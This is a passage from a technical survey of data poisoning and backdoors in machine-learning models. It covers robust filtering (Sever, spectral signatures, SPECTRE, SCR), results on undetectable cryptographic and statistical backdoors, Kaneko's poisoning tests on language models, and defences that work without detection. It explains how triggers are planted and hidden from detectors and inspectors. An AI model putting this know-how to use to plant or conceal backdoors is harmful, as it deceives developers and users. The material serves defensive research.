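For a convex loss, a small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum. If the parameters lie within a distance $r$ of the centre of the allowed region, the excess loss is of order $(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon + \gamma)\,r$. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only a critical point, where training on unlimited clean data would also stall. A network can have many critical points, and the theorem does not rule out that poisoned data led training to one with a high loss.

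### Spam and drug design

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron emails with the attacks that Koh and colleagues had designed to pass ordinary filters. They again trained support vector machines and tried 96 settings of the attack. In these tests the attacker only added points, although the theory also allows replacing clean ones. The percentages are relative to the clean data.

Without poisoning, the error was about 3%. With 1% poisoned data added, Sever's error was at most 7.3% under any of the attacks, while the worst errors for the other defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. Those defences removed examples with a high loss, a large gradient or a large distance from the centre, or fitted the model to random subsets as RANSAC does. One of them measured each gradient's distance from the average gradient, so it differed from Sever only in ignoring whether the gradients deviated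 along a shared direction.

With 3% poisoned emails added, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5% because the tests allowed only two rounds of removal. An example that a support vector machine classifies correctly by a sufficient margin has zero gradient, so some poisoned emails initially scored zero. Once Sever had removed the others, the retrained model misclassified these emails and their scores rose. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six most damaging attacks.

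The second test was a regression that predicts the activity of possible drugs, with 3,084 training examples and 410 features. The attackers chose points that would push all the model's parameters towards zero, so that it would predict the same value for every compound. With 10% poisoned points added, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51–2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence once the attack was strong enough, because they mainly removed clean points. TRIM failed in the same way against poison placed within the ordinary scatter of the data. Sever was only slightly better than the next-best method here, and the attack worked only when at least about 5% poisoned points were added.

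These results are encouraging, but the theorems do not explain them, because they require far more examples than the experiments used. For the type of classifier used on the emails, the theorem requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. That is about 500,000 at 1% poisoning, and the experiment had 4,137. For least-squares regression, the requirement is on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$, and $d^5$ is already more than 10 trillion with 410 features.

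The tested program was also simpler than the one in the theorem. It removed a fixed share of the data in a fixed number of rounds, whereas the theorem's version chooses a random threshold and stops when the variance is acceptable. The developer therefore has to guess how much of the data is poisoned. Diakonikolas and colleagues reported the attacks that hurt Sever most, but they mostly found them by varying the settings of attacks built for other filters. An attack designed around the gradient filter might do more damage.

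Another weakness is the assumption that variance is similar in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the gradients of real data often vary strongly in a few directions and little in the rest. A filter built on this assumption may flag genuine variation as poison, and if the developer raises the threshold to avoid this, poisoned points can also deviate further in every other direction without being removed. They suggest learning a representation in which the clean data fit the assumption better, but the developer would have to learn it from data that may be poisoned.

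### Robust averages in distributed training

In federated learning, many computers train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which averages them. A dishonest participant can send any numbers, whereas someone who poisons only the data can influence a gradient but not choose it freely. Computer scientists call participants that may behave arbitrarily "Byzantine", and call robust averaging of everyone's updates "Byzantine robust aggregation". This is robust mean estimation with one dimension for every parameter of the model.

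When a server filters model updates, each update has one dimension for every parameter in the model. Finding the direction of greatest variance exactly in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. A model with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, would need about $10^{18}$ operations each time the server ran the filter. Developers therefore split each update into short blocks and filter each block separately.

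Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, showed that filtering blocks of parameters separately loses the guarantee. The filter limits the error in each block to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but an attacker can cause an error of that size in every block at once. Splitting a million parameters into blocks of 1,000 gives 1,000 blocks, so the total error can be $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$ times as large as the limit for one block. With blocks of a fixed size, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, as it does when the developer takes the median of each coordinate.

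In their experiments, corrupting 20% of the updates reduced the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks under the same conditions reduced it by less than 5 percentage points. These figures do not carry over to an attacker who can only add examples to a training set, because 20% is a large share and the attackers in these experiments controlled the updates directly.

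Choudhary and colleagues regard computing time as a fundamental obstacle. They prove that, for a certain class of inputs, a fast way to compute a robust average would also give a fast way to approximate the direction of greatest variance. But they also note that approximate methods exist whose time grows as $n^2 d$, where $n$ is the number of updates. With 100 participants and a million parameters, that is about $10^{10}$ operations, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds, instead of $10^{18}$. With a few hundred participants, a server might therefore be able to filter whole updates and keep the guarantee. With many thousands of participants or a model of many billions of parameters, computing time becomes a serious obstacle again.

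## Can the same spectral methods find backdoored examples?

Guarantees of low average error do not cover backdoors, but a developer can still use the spectral filter to look for the poisoned points. After a backdoor attack, the attacker's target class contains two groups, its genuine members and the triggered examples that carry its label. If the centres of the two groups are far enough apart, the gap raises the variance along the line joining them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used this effect to clean image datasets in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*.

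### Filtering one class at a time

The method requires no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger, only an upper limit on the number of poisoned points.

1. Train a network on the suspect data, backdoor included.
2. For each class, compute the representation $h_i$ of every training example with that label, and the average $\bar h$ of these representations.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most, and give each example the score $\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
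4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the limit.
5. Train a new network from random parameters on the rest.

The developer does not know which class the attacker chose, so the filter removes examples from every class. With a limit of 250, it discards 375 pictures from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, about 7.5% of the data. Nearly all of these are clean, but losing them has little effect on accuracy. This filter runs only once, unlike the filter for means, which repeats its search until the variance looks normal.

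Tran and colleagues also tried the method directly on pixels, where it failed. A rough calculation shows that a one-pixel trigger adds far less variance than ordinary differences between pictures. Changing one pixel moves a CIFAR-10 picture by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 442. If 5% of a class carries a one-pixel trigger, the trigger adds at most $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 442^2 \approx 9{,}300$ to the variance in any direction. If overall brightness varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 50 levels, this alone produces a variance of $50^2 \times 3{,}072 \approx 7.7$ million in one direction. The filter would then remove the brightest and darkest pictures, whether or not they were poisoned.

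During training, the network has to learn to respond strongly to the trigger to fit the false labels. It can discard differences in brightness, which are only weakly related to the label. By the later layers, the poisoned pictures are therefore well away from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues found that the top direction in this representation clearly separated the two groups. The lengths of the vectors still overlapped a good deal, and a randomly chosen direction did not separate the groups either.

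### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the top direction is certain to work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If the group means $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poison}}$ satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

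then some threshold on the score has less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean points above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned points below it.

The required distance is $\sqrt{6/0.05} \approx 11$ standard deviations at 5% poisoning and about 35 at 0.5%. Rarer poison has to stand out more because the variance it adds is proportional to its share of the data.

The proof uses the formula for the variance of a mixture. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two means. Along any direction $u$ of length 1, the variance of the whole class is at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(u\cdot\Delta)^2$. Along $\Delta$ itself it is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, and the top direction $v$ cannot have less variance than that. Therefore

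$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \;\ge\; \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With 5% poisoning and a gap of $11\sigma$ between the clean and poisoned means, the means are at least $9.9\sigma$ apart along $v$. At $9.9\sigma$, the average of the whole class lies $0.5\sigma$ from the clean mean and $9.4\sigma$ from the poisoned one, so a threshold $5\sigma$ from that average is about $4.5\sigma$ from either mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/k^2$ of any distribution lies more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean, so at most about $1/4.5^2$, or 5%, of either group falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

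Even when the lemma holds, a filter that removes a fixed number of examples could leave some poison behind. Clean points outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1 in this example, so 5% of the clean points is nearly as many as all the poisoned ones. The finite-sample version also needs on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$ examples for a representation with $d$ dimensions. With the 4,096 dimensions that later researchers used for a similar network, this comes to more than 80,000 examples even without the logarithm, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000.

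However, Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and real representations are easier to separate. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added 500 pictures of cars to 5,000 pictures of cats. Each car was labelled as a cat and had one brown pixel. This moved the average representation by 7.3, which means the cars' mean was about 81 from the cats' mean. The clean cats had a standard deviation of about 14 in their widest direction, so the gap was less than $6\sigma$. The lemma requires $8\sigma$ at that share of poisoned examples, but the filter still found all 500 cars.

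### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows four of the attacks, each with 250 poisoned pictures added to the target class's 5,000 clean ones. Tran and colleagues call this 5%, as a share of the clean pictures. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data makes the mistake the attacker wants.

| Target class | Attack success rate, no defence | Poisoned pictures left after filtering | Success rate after retraining | Rate for a clean network |
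|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

For all the attacks tested on this type of network, the success rate after retraining was within 1.5 percentage points of the clean network's. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93.3%. The filter missed the most poisoned pictures when the attack had been least successful. This fits the explanation above, since a trigger that the network has only partly learned does not move the representations far. The 57 poisoned pictures that the filter left in the first row were too few to plant the backdoor again.

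A class with more variety could hide the poison, so Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets". The filter still removed every triggered car they labelled as a pet, and it missed at most six of the triggered pets they labelled as cars.

They also checked methods from robust optimisation, the family that includes Sever. These methods aim to keep the error on ordinary test data low, and they did not reliably detect the poisoned pictures. A likely reason is that a network that has learned the trigger fits the poisoned pictures well, so their loss and gradients are close to zero by the end of training.

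### When the top direction is the wrong one

In the lemma, $\sigma$ is the spread of the data in the direction where they vary most. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this can hide an otherwise conspicuous group of poisoned points. Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. The attacker supplies 5% of the class, with the same spread as the clean data but centred 12 units away along the narrow axis. The variance along that axis rises from 1 to $1 + 0.0475\times 12^2 = 7.84$. The variance along the wide axis is 100, so the filter scores the examples along that axis, where the poisoned points look like all the others.

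Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happens often on CIFAR-10. They correct for it by whitening the representations, which rescales them so that the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, whitening divides the wide axis by 10 and leaves the narrow one alone. The variances become 1 and 7.84, and the top direction now points at the poison.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean data, but the developer has only the mixture. The ordinary covariance of the whole class won't work because the poison has already inflated it, which is another case of masking. In the example, whitening with it would divide the narrow axis by $\sqrt{7.84} = 2.8$, leaving a variance of exactly 1 along both axes and no top direction. Hayase and colleagues therefore estimate the clean mean and covariance with the robust estimators of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

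For 4,096 dimensions and 5% poisoning, those estimators need several billion points, so SPECTRE first reduces the representation to the directions with the most variance, at most about 100 of them. Keeping too few can lose the direction that separates the poison, while keeping too many includes directions where the clean data have heavy tails, which mislead the covariance estimate. Fixing the number at 100 removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst test. SPECTRE instead tries each number and keeps the one that gives the whitened data the highest outlier score, which removed 98% on average and 87% in the worst test. It also predicts that the attacker's target is the class with the highest such score. This was correct in every test where the attack had worked on more than a third of triggered pictures.

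The outlier score used by Hayase and colleagues is a compromise between two simpler scores. One, used by Tran and colleagues, is the squared component along the top direction. The other is the squared distance from the centre, which counts all directions equally. Hayase and colleagues found cases where each fails. With 500 pictures carrying the same one-pixel trigger, the poisoned points varied so much among themselves that the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the two means. With few poisoned pictures, only one direction carried the signal, and the other directions obscured it in the distance from the centre. Their score gives every direction some weight, and more to those where the whitened data still vary most.

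The next table compares the two filters on CIFAR-10 when the attacker adds truck pictures labeled "deer". With the three-pixel trigger, each poisoned picture carries one of three pixels, and the test pictures carry all three. The stripe trigger is a faint, regular pattern over the whole picture.

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures added | Success rate, no defence | Removed by top direction | Success rate after | Removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after |
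|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |

In the third row the older filter was worse than no defence, probably because it removed only genuine deer from the class. SPECTRE also removed all the poison from clean-label attacks of the kind Turner and colleagues designed, in every case where more than a tenth of triggered pictures had fooled the undefended network. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

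Removing steps from SPECTRE shows how much the robust estimate contributes. Against the stripes, SPECTRE found 19 of the 500 poisoned pictures without whitening, 421 with whitening by the ordinary covariance, and 493 with whitening by the robust covariance. For 125 pictures poisoned with a single pixel, it found 0, 51 and 124. The ordinary covariance still helps because, after whitening has made the variance equal in every direction, poisoned points can lie further from the centre than most clean ones, and the score partly depends on that distance.

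SPECTRE did not always work. When the attacker used dogs and cats instead of trucks and deer, with three pixels and 125 poisoned pictures, SPECTRE found only one of the poisoned pictures, and the attack then succeeded on 67% of triggered pictures. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned pictures at an earlier layer than the one they examined. The theory doesn't help predict such failures, because the estimators' guarantee assumes normally distributed data and around a million examples, even for 50 directions. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave what it calls the first theoretical justification for SPECTRE, in a simplified setting.

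### SPECTRE against newer attacks

Tests by other researchers have been less favourable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) examined backdoors in distilled data sets, which are small artificial collections that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE could separate the poison on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another image set, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the researchers applied it only to the class that contained the poison.

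In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested their own detector and eight others against twelve backdoor attacks. They did not test the original filter of Tran and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found 86% of the poisoned pictures on average, more than any of the other seven existing detectors. But Yang and colleagues had given it the target class and the number of poisoned pictures, which a real developer would not know. Even with this information, it found only 54% of the poisoned pictures from an attack that slightly warps each picture, and 38% from a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class.

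On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SPECTRE's average was only 66%. Much of this drop seems to come from the small size of the classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training pictures each, so an attack that poisons 1% of the whole set puts about 500 poisoned pictures in the target class, as many as there are clean ones. SPECTRE relies on most pictures in a class being clean, which is no longer true at this level of poisoning. Against one attack of this size, it found 20% of the poison and wrongly flagged about 400 clean pictures, so most of the pictures it flagged were clean. With 5% of the whole set poisoned, poisoned pictures outnumber clean ones in the target class by about five to one. SPECTRE detected 82–83% of the poison in those attacks, about the same as the 83% expected from picking 2,500 of the 3,000 pictures in the class at random.

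### Using a few trusted examples

SCR, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by requiring a small set of trusted pictures, by default 30 per class. For every training picture, it looks for the mixture of trusted pictures from the same class whose representation comes closest:

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{\text{trusted}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1.$$

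The method chooses the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ separately for each picture to make the remainder $r_i$ small, with a mild penalty on large weights. It can therefore use trusted pictures of birds in flight to approximate a bird in flight, and different trusted pictures for a bird on a branch. The remainder contains what the trusted pictures cannot reproduce, such as the network's response to a trigger.

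A large remainder proves little by itself, since 30 pictures do not cover everything a class may contain. SCR looks for a shift that many pictures share. It models the remainders of each class as a mixture of two normal distributions, one centred at zero and one centred at an unknown point $u_c$, and measures the strength of the shift as $U_c = \lVert u_c\rVert/\sqrt d$. It then compares the classes with each other:

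$$Z_c = \frac{U_c - \text{median}(U)}{\text{MAD}(U)},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation. A class is suspect if $Z_c$ exceeds 10. SCR uses medians because a single poisoned class could otherwise mask itself by inflating the mean and standard deviation. Within a suspect class, SCR scores each picture by the component of its remainder along $u_c$ and flags those that score well above the trusted pictures.

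This works very well in Yang and colleagues' own tests. The table gives averages over all the attacks on each data set. False alarms are the share of clean training pictures flagged.

| Data | Attacks | SPECTRE, poison found | SPECTRE, false alarms | SCR, poison found | SCR, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 85.95% | 3.09% | 99.71% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 65.58% | 0.59% | 99.87% | 0.43% |
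| TinyImageNet | 9 | 66.13% | 0.29% | 99.81% | 0.23% |

After the researchers retrained the network without the pictures SCR had flagged, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three data sets. On unpoisoned data, SCR flagged no class and removed nothing. Without the screening of classes, SCR found as much poison as before but also flagged 47% to 63% of the clean pictures, because a direction fitted to the training pictures picks up chance patterns in them that the trusted pictures do not share.

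False alarms occur only in suspect classes, so they are more concentrated than the table suggests. If only the target class is suspect, 1.96% of the clean pictures in CIFAR-10 is nearly a fifth of that class. Losing these pictures seems tolerable, since accuracy on the target class after retraining was 93.0%, about the same as for a network trained on the original clean data. Removing exactly the poisoned pictures gave 95.3%.

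The comparison favours SCR in some respects. SCR uses trusted pictures to tell which part of a class is clean when most of the class is poisoned, and SPECTRE had none. SCR's detection got worse when it had only a few trusted pictures per class. Its screening also assumes that the attacker has a single target class, and an attack on more than half of the classes would move the medians. The twelve attacks were all designed before SCR, so the averages are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Yang and colleagues separately tested an attack designed against SCR, but the averages don't include it.

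Some attacks are designed to make poisoned and clean examples overlap in the network's representation, which weakens some detectors more than others. Against one such attack on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE detected 83% of the poisoned examples, while Beatrix, a detector based on correlations between activations, detected 41%. SCR detected 98.6% but raised more false alarms than usual. *TED++* (2025) traced pictures through a network layer by layer and found that poisoned ones drift away from the clean ones and later rejoin them, which misled a detector that compares each picture with its nearest neighbours. Tran and colleagues had argued in 2018 that an undetectable attack would have to prevent training from producing a spectral signature.

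## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

A backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. An attacker who controls only part of the training data can choose a trigger that resembles a natural feature of the data, and no detector can then distinguish the backdoor from such a feature without further assumptions. An attacker who controls the training itself can use cryptography to hide a backdoor, so that finding it would take an infeasible amount of computing.

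### A trigger or a feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these data tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. But a data set in which many cats wear hats could also arise without an attack, and no algorithm can distinguish the two cases from the data alone.

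ImageNet contains triggers that nobody planted. An attacker can make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else, and adding antlers tends to make CIFAR-10 models answer "deer". *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in models that look for security flaws in programs. The function strcpy is a legitimate warning sign because it is directly associated with unsafe memory use. The paper counts a feature as a natural backdoor only if the model relies on it far more than the wider evidence supports, and acknowledges that the boundary is not always clear.

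In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) studied a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly and sees the whole training set, but does not know how the attacker generates poisoned points. The detector has to work against every attacker whose distribution differs enough from the clean one. They proved that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector can guarantee a better result than guessing.

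To see why, suppose the clean data are spread evenly over $M$ possible examples, and the attacker draws poisoned points from a secret half of them. Every poisoned point could also be a clean one. The only evidence is that repeats turn up slightly too often, and repeats are rare until the sample has about $\sqrt M$ points. For CIFAR-10, which has $256^{3{,}072}$ possible pictures, $\sqrt M$ has about 3,700 digits. But real pictures are not spread evenly, and the theorem rules out only a detector that works against all attacks. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can succeed in specific cases.

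They also observed that researchers had tested almost all defences only on backdoored models, so the rate of false alarms was unknown. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector for language models that sets its threshold using clean models. The detector flagged every backdoor in the paper's tests, but its original version also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

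Since every detector needs assumptions, Khaddaj and colleagues examined the unstated ones in existing defences. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the network's representation. Some other defences assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones, which may be false in a clean-label attack. Some certified defences assume that a model can do well using only features shared by more examples than the attacker can poison, but many useful features are rare.

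### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's own success. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average margin on examples with a given feature when $k$ training examples have that feature. The margin measures how strongly the model favours an example's label over the alternatives. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

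the effect of one more such example. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of examples. A successful backdoor must raise the margin a great deal between $k=0$ and the full number of poisoned points, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

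To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. For each example, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts its margin from the list of training examples included. The coefficients form a matrix $W$, in which $W_{ij}$ is the effect of including example $i$ on the margin of example $j$. Poisoned examples raise one another's margins, because each helps to teach the trigger. With $n$ training examples, of which $p$ are poisoned, the detector therefore looks for the group of $p$ examples with the greatest mutual effect:

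$$\max_{v\in\{0,1\}^n,\;\sum_i v_i=p}\; v^\top\Big(W-\operatorname{diag}\big(\tfrac pn \mathbf 1^\top W\big)\Big)v,$$

where $v$ marks the chosen examples and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The subtraction corrects for examples whose margins respond strongly to the training data in general.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the solution is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature by more than $2pC\sqrt{\eta}\,n^{1/4}$, where $\eta$ is the mean squared error of the linear formulas and $C$ is a constant. With $p = 750$ poisoned examples among $n = 50{,}000$, the threshold is about $22{,}000\,C\sqrt\eta$, so the guarantee applies only if the formulas are very accurate. Finding the exact solution is also NP-hard. In practice they ran an approximate search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, scored each example by how often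 it appeared in the results, and usually removed the top-scoring 10%.

The table shows the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures that retrained networks classified correctly, for four of the eight attacks. Inverse self-paced learning is the defence that assumes training on poisoned examples does not help a network classify clean ones.

| Attack | Poisoned share | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
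|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 1.5% | 19.9 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| False labels | 5% | 12.9 | 13.6 | no result | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Clean labels, adversarial pictures | 5% | 41.9 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Clean labels, ordinary pictures | 10% | 52.1 | 71.9 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The new detector kept this accuracy between 83% and 85% against all eight attacks, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight tests, but much worse in the last row.

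In the second row, the detector at first did little better than guessing. Each network was trained on half of the data, which contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures. That was enough for the backdoor to reach its full effect, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the failure because they knew which pictures were poisoned, and a developer would not know this. If the data were clean, a detector that always removes a fixed share would also discard examples of the strongest natural features.

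### When most of the data are corrupt

Robust statistics needs assumptions for the same reason. For example, the spectral filter for means requires at least a limit on the variance of the clean data. Once half the data are corrupt, even a strong assumption can leave several possible answers, because there may be no way to tell which half is clean.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, deal with this by returning a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. This is called list-decodable learning, a model that Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. Let $\alpha = 1-\varepsilon$ be the share of clean data, and suppose that their variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. With at least $d/\alpha$ points in $d$ dimensions, the algorithm very probably returns a list of order $1/\alpha$ candidate means, one of which is within a distance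 of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

of the true mean. If only 10% of the data are clean, that is about ten candidates and an error of about $5.5\sigma$, ignoring constants, whatever the number of dimensions.

The list can be short because a false answer is convincing only if about as many points support it as support the true one, and the attacker has enough points to support only about $1/\alpha$ false answers. The algorithm first gives every data point its own estimate and confines all the estimates to a small ellipsoid. Poisoned points can affect the other estimates only by stretching the ellipsoid, and those that stretch it much can be identified as outliers. The algorithm removes these outliers, groups the remaining estimates into clusters, and returns one candidate per cluster.

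A developer can then use trusted examples to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect on the order of $\log m$ trusted examples to be enough for $m$ candidates, which may be far fewer than estimating the mean directly would take. But the choice can be no better than the best candidate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so estimates based on them had large errors even with trusted data. The paper studies when more accurate lists are possible.

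### A dishonest trainer

Cryptographic backdoors involve a more powerful attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

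One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's output if the signature is valid. A customer who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the honest model. This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that anyone who inspects the weights can easily find the checker.

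The other construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to particular kinds of model. One of them, called random Fourier features, classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and the numbers $b_i$ at random, and trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision.

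Apart from this pattern, the $g_i$ look like ordinary normal vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the difference, assuming that certain lattice problems, which also underlie modern encryption, are hard. The spectral filter fails because the $g_i$ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along $k$ but spread out as far as normal vectors do, so their variance in that direction does not reveal the pattern. Filtering the training data would not help either, since the trainer can use clean data and follow the prescribed algorithm exactly, tampering only with the random numbers.

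The theorem therefore does not show that someone who can only poison data has the same power. Goldwasser and colleagues think that the success of spectral defences makes undetectable poisoning unlikely. Their lattice construction also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$, and then use the backdoor on any other input.

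More recent work has tried to extend the result to realistic networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and studies pretrained image classifiers, whose weights don't come from one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. A trainer who chooses the matrix dishonestly knows a vector that, when added to any input, changes the input greatly but the output very little.

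In this construction, the honest and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution, so even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot reliably tell them apart. The total variation distance between them is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 0.1 when the layer compresses its input a hundredfold. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2022 lattice backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because an efficient attacker without the key can find adversarial examples at least as strong.

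Detection can be hard even without cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a network has any patch that forces a chosen class on every input that contains it. For networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, this problem is complete for a complexity class that contains NP and is probably larger. This is a worst-case result, and typical networks may be much easier to check.

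### Why poisoning alone gives no cryptographic protection

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who relies on false labels cannot hide the trigger rule in this way. The backdoor works only if the model learns the rule from the attacker's examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

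Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, the backdoor activated if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. Under a harder rule, the backdoor activated if a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

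The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, and getting them may be the hardest part. It is about recovering the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, as in gradient matching.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor might try to remove it by training the model further. However, the 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network so that its gradient is zero for every loss, which means further training has no effect. The customer might also average the model's answers over small random changes to the input, but this fails if the trainer has corrupted all the nearby inputs as well.

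In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead query the model at random inputs far from the suspicious one. A model that is accurate on average must be right on most random inputs, even if an attacker has corrupted its answers on rare ones. Suppose the true labels are a linear function of the input, and the customer wants the label of $x^*$. The method picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to $x^*$. It repeats this with new random points and takes the median of the results, so a few corrupted answers do no harm.

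This method amplifies small errors. With 100 features, two such points might lie at distances 0.98 and 0.99 from $x^*$, because random points in high dimensions concentrate near the boundary of the allowed region. An error of 0.001 in each label can then produce an error of $0.001\times(0.98+0.99)/0.01\approx0.2$ at $x^*$. The table shows what the method requires for each function class that Goldwasser and colleagues cover, with $n$ features.

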